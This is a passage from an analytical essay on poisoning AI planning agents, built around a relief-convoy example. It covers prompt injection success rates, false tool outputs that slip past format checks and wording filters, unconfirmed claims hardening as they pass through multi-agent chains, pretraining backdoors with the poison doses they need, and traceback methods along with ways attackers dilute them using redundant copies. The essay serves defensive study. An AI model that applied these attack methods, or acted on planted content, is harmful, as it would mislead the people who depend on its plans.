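| Coding with a limited set of terminal tools | On | 200 | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |

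If every computer scenario had been equally vulnerable, with a 17.8% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts would have succeeded in about 86% of them. The actual figure was still below 80% after 200 attempts, so some scenarios were probably very hard to attack, while attacks on others succeeded quickly. An average over scenarios can therefore hide a single reliable weakness that would be enough for an attacker.

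The agent's tools affected the attack success rate even more than the number of attempts did. With the same model, the rate was 0% for the coding agent and 78.6% for the agent that operated a computer. A computer agent has to read whatever appears on the screen, including text from strangers, and it can click on almost anything. The coding agent in this test had fewer tools and probably met less varied material. Extra safeguards, used alongside the model's own training, stopped some but not most of the attacks on the computer agent.

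For a planning system, the relevant number of attempts depends on who can write to its sources. An attacker who can send messages to the patrol feed all day may get hundreds of attempts, while one who has to get each file past a careful archivist may get only one or two before the archivist becomes suspicious.

### False answers in the right format

Almost all these figures measure whether models follow planted instructions. The studies rarely cover attacks that work without such instructions, apart from MCP Security Bench's tests of tools that request too much data. None measures how often a model accepts a false answer from a tool. Shaikh and Montaruli looked for leaked secrets and acknowledge that they did not measure damage to the accuracy of information.

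A false answer is usually harder to notice. Suppose the northern road is 200 kilometres long and the travel-time tool returns 5 hours 50 minutes instead of 4 hours 10 minutes. The southern road, at 5 hours 30 minutes, now appears quicker, so the model recommends it. The false time implies an average speed of 34 kilometres an hour and the true time implies 48, both believable for loaded trucks on a poor road.

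When software expects a tool to return a duration, it can reject anything else, including a planted instruction. A false duration passes the same check, and a stricter limit on the range of values would catch only attackers who choose implausible ones. A false duration also contains nothing that would prompt the model to refuse it.

Even planted instructions can escape a filter that looks for suspicious wording. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that checked tool descriptions for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because these legitimately mentioned another tool by name. All three checks would also miss false data such as a wrong driving time.

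The agency could check the driving time with a second tool, but as with the patrols, agreement would count as evidence only if the two tools used different map data. The officer could also compare the driving time with times from earlier trips. That works for a road the agency uses every week, but it is much less useful in a disaster or a war, when a sudden increase may well be real.

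## How one false input affects a whole plan

A question-answering system that accepts a false driving time gives one wrong answer. A planning system goes on to use that time when it chooses the road, the departure hour and the amount of fuel, so one false input can change most of a plan. In symbols, each step $s_i$ of a plan depends on the context $c$ and on the steps before it:

$$s_i=h_i(c,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

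Each $h_i$ stands for one step, such as choosing a road or adding up fuel. If the system does every step correctly, the steps will agree with one another whether or not $c$ is true, so checking the arithmetic or comparing parts of the plan with each other cannot reveal a false statement in $c$.

### One message about a bridge

Suppose someone wants the relief agency's planner to choose the southern road, and falsely tells a lorry driver that the northern bridge is down. The driver repeats this to a patrol leader, who honestly reports it, naming the driver as the source and adding that the patrol has not seen the bridge.

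The agency's planning system has several agents. The first summarizes the day's patrol messages, shortening the report to "northern bridge down". The second reads only the summary and rules out the northern road, as its standing instructions require. The third calculates fuel and timing, including the 45-minute rest the agency requires after four and a half hours of driving.

| Part of the plan | With the bridge open | After the false report |
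|---|---|---|
| Road | Northern | Southern |
| Distance | 200 km | 260 km |
| Driving time | 4 h 10 min | 5 h 30 min |
| Rest stop | None | 45 min |
| Arrival, leaving at 7:00 | 11:10 | 13:15 |
| Fuel for twelve trucks, one way | 840 litres | 1,092 litres |
| Fallback | Southern road | None |

Every figure in the last column is correct for the southern road. The distance, fuel and arrival time in the officer's plan all agree, and she cannot tell from the plan that everything depends on what one driver said. Omissions spread in the same way. *AgentAsk* (2025) describes how a unit or condition that one agent leaves out becomes a wrong default once later steps build on it.

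### How a rumour becomes a fact

The damage began when the summary dropped the patrol leader's caution. Models often do this even without an attacker. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the stage at which a military staff defines the problem before proposing solutions. The models read packets of ten to twelve documents about invented crises, including unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures, and wrote a brief on each crisis. Experts had listed 1,257 items that a good brief should contain or avoid, and the best model got 62% of them right.

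The experts flagged several mistakes in advance, including treating an unconfirmed report as fact. The models made the flagged mistakes at 44% of the opportunities in the part of the brief that sets out known facts. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues warn that "a fact hardened here propagates through the plan". The 44% figure is rough, because both the human experts and the grading model agreed less about these mistakes than about omissions.

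Repeated summarising can introduce further errors. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested chains of five agents, each of which summarised a claim for the next. The claims were ones that Wikipedia had too little evidence to support or refute. When all five agents used the same model, 63% of the claims still had their original meaning at the end. With five different models, only 31% did, and 21% of the final versions contradicted the original. The agents were instructed to write a "verified" summary, which may have made them sound certain even though they had no means of verifying anything.

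Cao and Dou then attached to each claim a record that gave its source and marked it as unsupported. With these records, about 97% of claims kept their meaning in the same-model chains. This is encouraging, but the models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters. The record also put the claim in its own field, which probably made it easier to copy exactly, so the source information may explain only part of the result.

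Sometimes the next agent receives a warning but does not act on it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes a handoff in which the next agent can see that an approval is missing but does not treat this as a reason to wait. In the convoy case, the summary might keep the word "unconfirmed", and the second agent might still rule out the northern road without asking anyone to check the bridge.

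### Agents that rely on one another

The second agent could also have searched for other evidence about the bridge. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) gives some idea of how much an agent defers to the one before it. The study compared the view each agent received with the view the same model reached from the evidence alone. The two differed in 366 of 576 handoffs, and in 58% of those cases the receiving agent passed on the view it received unchanged.

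Written reasons had more influence than numbers. Removing the reasons from the handoff reduced measured drift from 0.097 to 0.021, while removing only the numbers reduced it to 0.067. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) cites a study of debates between agents in which even empty reasoning led 20% to 39% of otherwise resistant agents to adopt an error. Developers may therefore limit how far a mistake spreads by having agents exchange short status fields instead of paragraphs.

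Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how a single false statement spreads through six common multi-agent frameworks. They gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six frameworks, every agent came to rely on it, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. In the two frameworks built around a coordinating agent, an error that started with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that started with an agent at the edge of the network reached only 10% to 16% of them. The agent that summarises the patrol feed is closer to a coordinator, because everything later in the plan depends on its summary.

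This experiment probably overstates how easily a patrol message would spread. Xie and colleagues placed the notice in the agent's standing instructions, which models learn to give more weight than outside material.

Chains of agents can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had agents refine one another's answers on ten subjects, in chains of different lengths. In the three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported or incorrect claims fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last, although factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. But the subjects included photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, which every model had learned a great deal about in training, whereas the convoy agents could not have learned from training whether a particular bridge was standing that morning.

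### Conclusions saved for later

Once the officer approves the plan, the system may save "northern bridge down" to its memory. If the summary dropped the warning, the saved note probably lacks it too, and a warning that survived the summary may still be lost when the note is saved. In tests reported in *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), five small models that compressed text for agent memory lost the meaning of an "unverified" label in 36% to 90% of cases. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes agents that filed projections in a shared knowledge base as if they were measurements, so later readers could not tell the two apart.

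A week later, another planner retrieves both the saved note and the old convoy plan. It now has two records that agree, but both come from the same driver, which is the same mistake as with the three patrols that had all spoken to one driver. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents interact in company workflows, lists this as a separate risk, "false corroboration from shared provenance". The plan has also removed some of the evidence that could correct it, because truck drivers who no longer use the northern road cannot report that the bridge is still standing.

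The later a correction arrives, the more work there is to undo. By the time a patrol reaches the northern bridge, the agency may have bought fuel for the longer route and told the hospital to expect the trucks after one o'clock. Xie and colleagues found that an average of 1.0 rounds of work already contained the error when someone intervened at the second step, and 3.9 when someone intervened at the sixth. They did not measure whether the late corrections failed.

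### Why a planner can't ignore what it reads

It might seem safest to stop outside material from influencing the planner's actions at all. But the officer may have asked for exactly that influence, for example by telling the system to use the southern road if the northern bridge is down. Wang and colleagues, whose survey covers prompt injection in agents, call this a context-dependent task. In a static task, the user's request $q$ settles the whole sequence of actions in advance. In a context-dependent task, the action $a_t$ at step $t$ also depends on $o_{t-1}$, what the agent has just observed:

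$$a_t=\pi(q,o_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the rule the agent uses to choose an action. A defence that keeps $o_{t-1}$ from affecting $a_t$ blocks the attack but also stops the agent from doing the task. Of the 41 defences in the survey, 34 could not support context-dependent tasks, and none of the five existing benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined included such tasks.

They therefore built AgentPI, a benchmark published in February 2026. It has 200 test cases, ten for each combination of five task types and four settings (banking, travel, office work and workplace chat). They tested eight defences on it. The table shows what each task type would look like in the convoy example and gives the results for Progent and Melon, two defences that check an agent's actions as it works.

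| Task type | Convoy version | What the attack changes | Attack success with Progent or Melon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a named tool | "Get the time from the travel-time tool" | The tool that the agent calls | Near zero |
| Filling in a value | Copy a load limit from a survey | The value | Still high |
| Following a condition | "Go south if the bridge is down" | Whether the condition seems true | Still high |
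| Calculating | Find the quickest road | The result | Still high |
| Following delegated instructions | "Follow the checklist in the partner's file" | What the agent takes as part of the checklist | Near zero |

The two defences did well when an attack led to an action that the rules could identify as forbidden, but did little when false information led the agent to take a permitted action. For example, the rules allow the agent to send trucks by the southern road, which would be the right choice if the bridge were down.

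The protection also interfered with the agent's normal work. With Progent, the agent completed less than 30% of legitimate tasks even when nobody was attacking. Another defence, Task Shield, made the agent take about three times as long. Simpler measures, such as marking where outside text begins and ends, left the agent about as useful as before but stopped almost no attacks.

Wang and colleagues ran these tests only on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current models are much better at refusing planted instructions. That improvement helps less against a false condition. A stronger model would follow the officer's request more reliably, and if its context contained a false bridge report, doing so would still mean sending the trucks south.

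### What the reviewer can see

The convoy officer has the final say, but the system may offer her only a choice between leaving at six and leaving at seven, both by the southern road. Neither option prompts her to ask the most useful question, which is whether anyone has seen the broken bridge. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn about this narrowing of choices in military systems.

Experiments on automation bias suggest that the convoy officer would often accept the plan. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed it in about 65% of cases, even though instruments they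 knew to be reliable contradicted it. The officer is in a weaker position than those students because she has no instrument that shows the state of the bridge.

Experience with AI seems to affect automation bias, but not linearly. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, so officers with training and real responsibility may behave differently.

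Newer research suggests the same is true of language models. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* reported in March 2026 that Wharton researchers had found "cognitive surrender", in which users relied on a model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring such effects among its own users.

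*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College study, argues that an AI system's past reliability is weak support for trusting its plans. An operator can check a tank identification against the original image, but nobody can know in advance whether a course of action will work, and a failed plan may still have been the best one available. A poisoned input weakens that support further, because the system built its record on data that had not been poisoned.

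### The reply from staff procedure

Military staffs have procedures for dealing with false reports, a problem that predates computers. They separate facts from assumptions, list the information the commander still needs, and mark which decisions depend on it. A careful staff officer would record the broken bridge as an assumption, send a patrol to check, and keep both roads in the plan until the patrol reported back.

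This procedure can keep a single lie from ruining a plan. Developers can build it into software, and the chains with source records suggest that doing so would help. But current models are bad at the parts that matter most here. In MA-Bench, they met 31% of the requirements on the information a commander needs and 38% of those on decision points, compared with 72% on constraints. MA-Bench had no briefs by human staffs for comparison, so the results do not show that people would have done better.

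Automation also removes some of the people who carried out the procedure and who might have asked where a report came from. Pfaff explains that staff in older headquarters collected reports by hand and gained confidence in them through corroboration. AI now does much of the sorting and matching, and people mostly interpret the result. He cites the fire support element of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which used AI to do with 20 people what had taken far more during the Iraq War.

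Faster planning makes the problem worse because checking has not sped up as much. Software may draft a new convoy plan in a minute, but a patrol still takes as long as before to drive to the bridge and check it. A commander who waits for the patrol loses most of the time the software saved.

When many plans share a source, one false input can make them all wrong at once. Suppose 40 convoy plans each have a 5% chance of relying on a false report. If 40 staffs use separate reports, about two plans will be wrong on average, and the other convoys can make up for them. If all 40 plans draw on one shared record, the average is still two, but there is a 5% chance that all 40 are wrong on the same day. The outdated label in Minab could have caused similar errors, since any plan that used the same database entry would have repeated the mistake.

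### Public tests of military planners

There is little public testing of AI military planners under false inputs. The closest example from 2026 is *WARBENCH*, a benchmark by Li, Wang and colleagues that tested nine models on 136 anonymised scenarios from conflicts since 1945. The team replaced some tactical details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, and three language models scored each decision from 0 to 1.

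Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, scored 0.84 with the original information, 0.74 with 40% of the information removed, and 0.48 with 40% of the details contradicted. Conflicting reports therefore did considerably more harm than gaps. Li and colleagues found that models tended to pick one account and ignore the contradiction instead of weighing the sources or becoming more cautious.

The test contradicted 40% of the details, far more than the one false message in the convoy example. The team also placed the changes at random, whereas an attacker would choose the detail that mattered most. Each scenario required only one decision, so the benchmark could not show how an error affects the later steps of a longer plan. MA-Bench is closer to real staff work, but its unconfirmed reports were not attempts to deceive a model.

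Neither benchmark tested a system in military service, though armed forces may run such tests in secret. An Anthropic official told Washington Technology that the company's main worry about how its model was being used was that it had not validated the model for compiling target lists. Park and colleagues list security and robustness among the problems that still limit the use of AI planners in critical military work.

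## Are these attacks easier to mount than weight-level backdoors?

An attacker could send the relief agency's trucks south by putting a false report in the planner's context, or by tampering with the model's training to make it favor the southern road whenever a request mentions medical supplies. Four premises support the claim that the false report is easier: writing to a source takes less access than altering training data or model files, the attacker needs no training run, the effect starts as soon as the system reads the material, and the same false content can affect different models.

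All four have some supporting evidence. But backdoors are easier to mount than researchers once assumed, and false content often has to compete with true content, so these attacks are easier than backdoors only for some sources.

### Access

Experiments on poisoned databases assume the attacker has very little access. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), for example, the attacker controls some of the indexed documents but cannot change the question or the search software. Surveyors from three organisations can upload files to the relief agency's archive, while presumably only a few of the model developer's employees can change the model's weights.

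However, models learn their weights from training data, and much of that data comes from the open web. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the developer's methods but can add text to the data used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Anyone who can post online has a chance of adding such text.

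The chance of getting into the training data is small. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated it for comments posted under web pages, using stored copies of pages so that the experiment affected no live site. Only 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the comments that the researchers inserted, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor or foreign-language text. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product:

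$$p = 0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

An attacker who needs $n$ documents in the training data therefore has to try about $n/p$ pages. For 250 documents, which were enough to plant a simple backdoor in one set of experiments, that is about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could reach that many by automating the comments. Retrieval studies have no comparable figure.

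Some backdoors also require access to the context. Hu and colleagues tested a rare string of characters as a trigger, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The attacker therefore needs the same access as for context poisoning, as well as a way into the training data. Their other trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name. The victim's own request supplies this trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything after training.

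The claim that these attacks are easier to mount than weight-level backdoors is weakest for well-protected sources, such as a classified archive with vetted contributors or a feed that accepts only signed messages. These may be as hard to write to as a model's files. No public measurements settle this, but an archive has to accept new material from many people every day, while a model's files change only when someone updates them. A signed message can also be false, so an attacker may only have to deceive a contributor, though that could be difficult if contributors check what they hear.

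Model files are not always well protected. Many developers download models from public sites such as Hugging Face. Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025) report in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* that one company's scanner checked 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models. Some of these features looked like backdoors built into a model's structure, though no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them.

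### Training and cost

Context poisoning needs no training run, and an attacker who poisons training data doesn't have to run the training either, because the developer unknowingly trains on the poisoned data at their own expense. The difference in cost to the attacker therefore depends largely on how many poisoned texts each attack needs. PoisonedRAG added five short texts per question, and later context-poisoning attacks added one.

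Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. Researchers had assumed that it would increase, because larger models train on more text and the attacker would have to poison a fixed share of it. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models write gibberish after a certain phrase. This worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

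The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts an already trained model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning data is usually harder for attackers to reach than web text, although the team notes that outside contractors often supply it.

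Gibberish would be of little use to an attacker who wanted to redirect a convoy. The models trained from scratch also had not gone through post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant or agent, and Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor would survive those stages.

Hu and colleagues tested this a year later with a more demanding behaviour. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the agent ran that command at least once in 32 tries, using the more effective of the two types of poisoned text tested.

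| Parameters | Everyday trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

The backdoor clearly survived post-training, but it took far more than 250 documents. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked for 1.4% of requests in a single run, compared with 20.0% in a similar run at the full dose of about 500,000. Hu and colleagues did not try smaller doses with the everyday trigger, so the number of documents it needs to work reliably is unknown.

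It is also unclear how these results apply to the much larger models in use today. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for poisoned comments that favoured one company over a rival. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Later training may override a general preference more easily than a specific response to a trigger, but neither group tested this.

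Editing a finished model's weights directly can also be quick and cheap. Tanveer (2026) found this with one small model in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, but results on other models were uneven.

The remaining advantage of context poisoning is that it is easier to test. Researchers can test whether a false document misleads a model by giving it the document and asking a question, but they have to train a model to test whether poisoned training data works. Fendley and colleagues point out that many studies of training-data poisoning assume the attacker knows the developer's training procedure and can run such tests in advance. A real attacker often wouldn't know the procedure.

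Attacks through the model's context may be less effective than weight-level backdoors. *BadTemplate* (2026), a study of backdoors that need no training, describes context attacks as requiring far fewer resources than training-time attacks but being less effective overall. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of attacks on how models reason, reaches a similar conclusion and explains that a few misleading examples in the context have to compete with what the model learned in training. Both comparisons concern text that steers a model's behaviour, so they apply less well to a false load limit, which need not conflict with anything the model learned. PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate is about as high as the best result for the agent backdoor, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

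### Delay and competition

A false survey uploaded to an archive can change a plan drafted a few minutes later, once the archive has indexed it. Poisoned training text has no effect until the developer has collected it, trained a model on it and released the model. That probably takes months, and the attacker can't control when it happens.

But the attacker can't control when, or whether, a system reads a false document. The chance that it affects a particular plan is a product of four probabilities:

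$$P = P(\text{accepted})\times P(\text{still there})\times P(R)\times P(A\mid R)$$

The last two factors are retrieval and adoption, which together gave 54% in the earlier example. If the archivist accepts only half of such files, and there is an 80% chance that nobody removes the file before the question comes up, the result drops to about 22%.

Correct documents in the database lower the attack's success rate further, but by less than a defender might hope. *MIRAGE* (2025) tested a single false document against different numbers of correct ones on biomedical questions. The attack succeeded for 78% of questions when the database held one correct document and for 63% when it held five. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared 432 retrieval set-ups. Adding a clean second database lowered the attack success rate by about 4 percentage points on average,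 and poisoning that database as well raised it by about 6.

Results also vary widely between laboratories. *RAGuard* (2026), which proposes defences for retrieval systems, recorded attack success rates of only 3% to 10% against similarity search before adding them. These figures are rough, since each came from between 33 and 190 questions, but they are far below 97%.

A false document is also easier to remove, because an archivist can delete it or a newer survey can replace it. Removing an effect from a model's weights may require costly retraining, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down or make them unavailable. However, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoors, and *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (2026) treats this fading as an inherent limit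 on how long backdoors last. Fading isn't inevitable in the short run, since Hu and colleagues' everyday trigger worked for 92.0% of requests after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last.

Correcting the source does not always help against poisoned training data. Many developers train on periodic copies of Wikipedia, and Hershkovitz notes that a false statement in one of these copies can persist for months or years after an editor corrects the live site.

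### The same document, different models

A false document can mislead any model that reads it, whereas a weight-level backdoor affects only the poisoned model and models built from it. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, gave six models the same health documents, one at a time, and checked whether the answers agreed with medical evidence. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed for three of the models, when the question was neutral and the document was of the most misleading type.

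| Model | General health, no document | General health, false document | COVID-19, no document | COVID-19, false document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.6 | 2.6 | 86.3 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 4.4 | 86.3 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4 | 0.9 | 86.3 | 20.7 |

All three gave far fewer correct answers after reading one false document. The drop was somewhat smaller for questions about COVID-19. The researchers think this may be because developers had trained them to resist misinformation on that subject. Developers are unlikely to have done the same for details such as the load limit of a minor bridge.

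These figures come from fewer than 30 questions per subject, and the team gave the document to the model directly, so the figures don't account for retrieval. Different encoders may rank the same document differently. The models did much better when they also received helpful documents.

The strength of the effect also varies between models. In the experiments by Pereira and colleagues, attacks on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than attacks on Llama 4 Scout, which declined to answer more often. AgentPoison showed an even larger gap between two models. An attacker who doesn't know which model a planner uses can therefore expect some effect but can't predict how strong it will be.

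### The two kinds of attack compared

In the table below, "measured" means that at least one experiment, often on small or older models, supports the entry. "Reasoned" means that the entry follows from how the systems work.

| | Context poisoning | Weight-level backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Permission to write to a source, or influence over someone who has it (reasoned) | A way into the training data or the model's files (reasoned); about 0.13% of attempts through web comments would reach the training data (measured) |
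| Cost | One to five documents per targeted question (measured) | 250 documents for gibberish; about 500,000 in the most successful test on agents (measured) |
| Delay | Almost none after retrieval, but retrieval may never happen (reasoned) | Probably months for poisoned web text; less for edited model files (reasoned) |
| Reach | Different models that read the source, with varying success (measured) | Every user of the model, and possibly of models built from it (reasoned) |
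| Persistence | Until someone deletes or replaces the material, unless copies remain (reasoned) | Can survive post-training but may fade with more clean training (measured) |
| Precision of the trigger | Usually a subject or a set of similar questions (measured) | Can be very precise (measured) |
| Survival when the model is replaced | The material stays in the source (reasoned), but the new model may be harder to mislead (measured) | Usually lost, unless the new model shares the old one's weights or poisoned training data (reasoned) |

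Weight-level backdoors are more precise than poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents ran the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent, and most of the backdoored models that Souly and colleagues checked ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. A false survey may come up for similar questions that the attacker didn't mean to target, which gives more people a chance to notice it.

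Context poisoning has an advantage over weight-level backdoors when the model is replaced. If the relief agency switches to another company's model, the false survey is still in the archive, whereas a backdoor in the old weights is gone. Childress and colleagues describe an experiment on image classifiers in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean data. The weight-level backdoor then worked in less than 2% of cases, while a backdoor built into the model's structure still worked in 96.2%. A developer who retrains a model but keeps its design may therefore not get rid of every hidden behaviour.

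### Where the claim holds

The claim is well supported for the open web, shared repositories and third-party tools. Outsiders can write to many websites and shared repositories, and one document may be enough to change an answer. An attacker who tried to poison a model's training data through the same website would need hundreds of documents or more to get through the filters, and would have to wait for the next model. A tool's provider already controls what the tool returns and can change the tool after users have come to trust it, as happened with the fake Postmark server.

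The claim is doubtful for classified archives and authenticated feeds. If a curator rejects 99 out of 100 false files, as in the earlier example, an attacker would need about 100 attempts on average to get one in, far fewer than the 190,000 web pages in the training example. But the number of attempts is a poor guide to difficulty, because a rejected web comment has almost no consequences for the attacker, while a file rejected from an intelligence archive could start an investigation that ends the operation.

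On a closed network, a weight-level backdoor could be easier to mount than an attack on the archive. The archive may contain nothing from the open web, but the language model that reads it was probably trained on web data before it was installed. It is still unknown whether an attacker could use that data to put a useful backdoor into a large commercial model, and whether the backdoor would survive the developer's own training and checks.

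## Are they easier to audit?

Suppose the convoy takes the southern road because of the false survey, and a week later a driver mentions that much heavier lorries cross the northern bridge every day. The relief agency now has to find out why its planner ruled out the bridge and keep it from happening again, though it would have preferred to catch the false survey before the trucks left.

An audit involves three tasks: tracing a bad output to its cause, repairing the system, and detecting poison before the system uses it. One of these tasks could be easier for context poisoning than for a weight-level backdoor, and another no easier.

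The argument that context is easier to audit than weights is that people can read it, software can save a copy of it, an engineer can rerun the model with one item removed, and an administrator can delete a bad item from its source without retraining anything. Weights are easy to save too, but they are billions of numbers that mean nothing individually, so nobody can find the cause of a bad plan by reading them.

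### Removing one document at a time

An engineer who has the saved context can test how much each document contributed to the decision. Let $c$ be the context and $c\setminus d_i$ the same context without document $d_i$. The document's effect is the difference it makes to the probability of the bad plan:

$$\Delta_i=P_\theta(\text{bad plan}\mid c)-P_\theta(\text{bad plan}\mid c\setminus d_i)$$

If removing the false survey lowers the probability of the bad plan from 60% to 5%, its effect is 55 percentage points, and the engineer has probably found the cause. The engineer has to repeat each test several times, because a model that gives the bad plan 60% of the time will give a different one in 40% of runs even when nothing has been removed.

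The engineer should also remove the document from the saved context, not from the archive. If the search runs again, the next-closest document takes its place, and any change in the plan may be due to the replacement. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) lists this among the main difficulties of traceback.

With ten retrieved documents, removing each in turn takes 10 reruns. Removing every pair takes 45, because the number of ways to choose $k$ documents from $n$ is

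$$\binom{n}{k}=\frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

If the engineer repeats each test five times, these become 50 and 225 runs.

Testing pairs of documents matters because removing one at a time can miss causes that produce the same mistake independently. Suppose the archive holds two false surveys that both give the limit as 15 tonnes. When the engineer removes one, the model reads the same figure in the other and still sends the trucks south. Each survey therefore appears to have almost no effect, and the plan changes only when the engineer removes both. The problem doesn't arise when the model needs both documents to make the mistake, since removing either one then corrects the plan.

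An attacker can exploit this by adding more copies. PoisonedRAG used five false texts per question, and if any one of them is enough to mislead the model, the engineer has to remove all five. Ten documents can form 252 different groups of five, so practical methods avoid trying every group.

### How well traceback works

RAGForensics, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the five texts closest to the question and has a language model judge whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether the text is true. The software removes the texts that do and repeats the search until it has five texts that pass. The model judges each text separately, so one false text can't affect its judgement of another.

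The researchers tested RAGForensics on three attacks and three question benchmarks, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and normally five poisoned texts per question. It classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of texts correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of honest texts and missing at most 3.2% of poisoned ones. A simpler method, which had the model answer the question using each text alone and checked whether its answer matched the wrong one, missed 24% to 38% of PoisonedRAG's texts. The researchers also tried attacks designed to fool RAGForensics, for example by including the correct answer in the poisoned text, and it missed at most 4.7% of those poisoned texts.

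A flagged text may come from an honest mistake rather than an attacker. A surveyor who misread a sign would produce a text that pushes the system towards the wrong answer just as strongly. This is not a major drawback for the agency, which needs to find the mistake whoever made it. RAGForensics can also help identify errors that don't come from the documents. It removes the flagged texts and asks the system the question again, and if the same wrong answer comes back, the error probably comes from the model.

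Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, looks for the exact words that caused a wrong answer. During normal use, it saves the retrieved texts, the full prompt, the answer and the position of each text in the prompt. When an answer looks wrong, it first blanks out the part of a text that matches the answer and reruns the model. If this doesn't help, it tests up to five passages, then up to five sentences in the most suspicious passage, then up to 12 phrases. These tests take at most 22 reruns, and a final stage then repeatedly halves the chosen phrase. If the wrong behaviour continues, RAGCharacter keeps the blanks in place and starts another round, so it can also find several false statements that support each other. By default it stops after three rounds.

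The researchers tested RAGCharacter on six models and five attacks. They scored it with F1, which is 1 when the marked characters are exactly the poisoned ones and 0 when the two don't overlap. Average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, a noisier benchmark built from web searches. For the hardest attack on MS MARCO, about 23% of the characters RAGCharacter marked were not poisoned.

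These scores cover only answers that matched one of the attacker's false answers. For five of the six models, between 25% and 48% of the answers on MS MARCO matched none of the false answers, compared with 3% to 17% on Natural Questions. Some of those answers may have been correct, and others may have been errors that the poison caused indirectly, which this method isn't meant to trace. Similarly, RAGForensics can't trace attacks meant to cause random wrong answers instead of a chosen one.

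A convoy plan is harder to trace than a short answer. The plan contains the words "southern road" and the false survey contains "15 tonnes", so a search for matching words finds nothing. The engineer would have to trace the choice of road to the load limit, and then the load limit to the survey. When several agents work in sequence, each has its own context and needs its own log. The second agent's log might show that it ruled out the northern road because of the words "northern bridge down", but only the first agent's log would lead to the patrol message and the lorry driver. The error rates above come from single questions, and an investigation with several steps has more chances to go wrong.

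### Finding the cause in the weights

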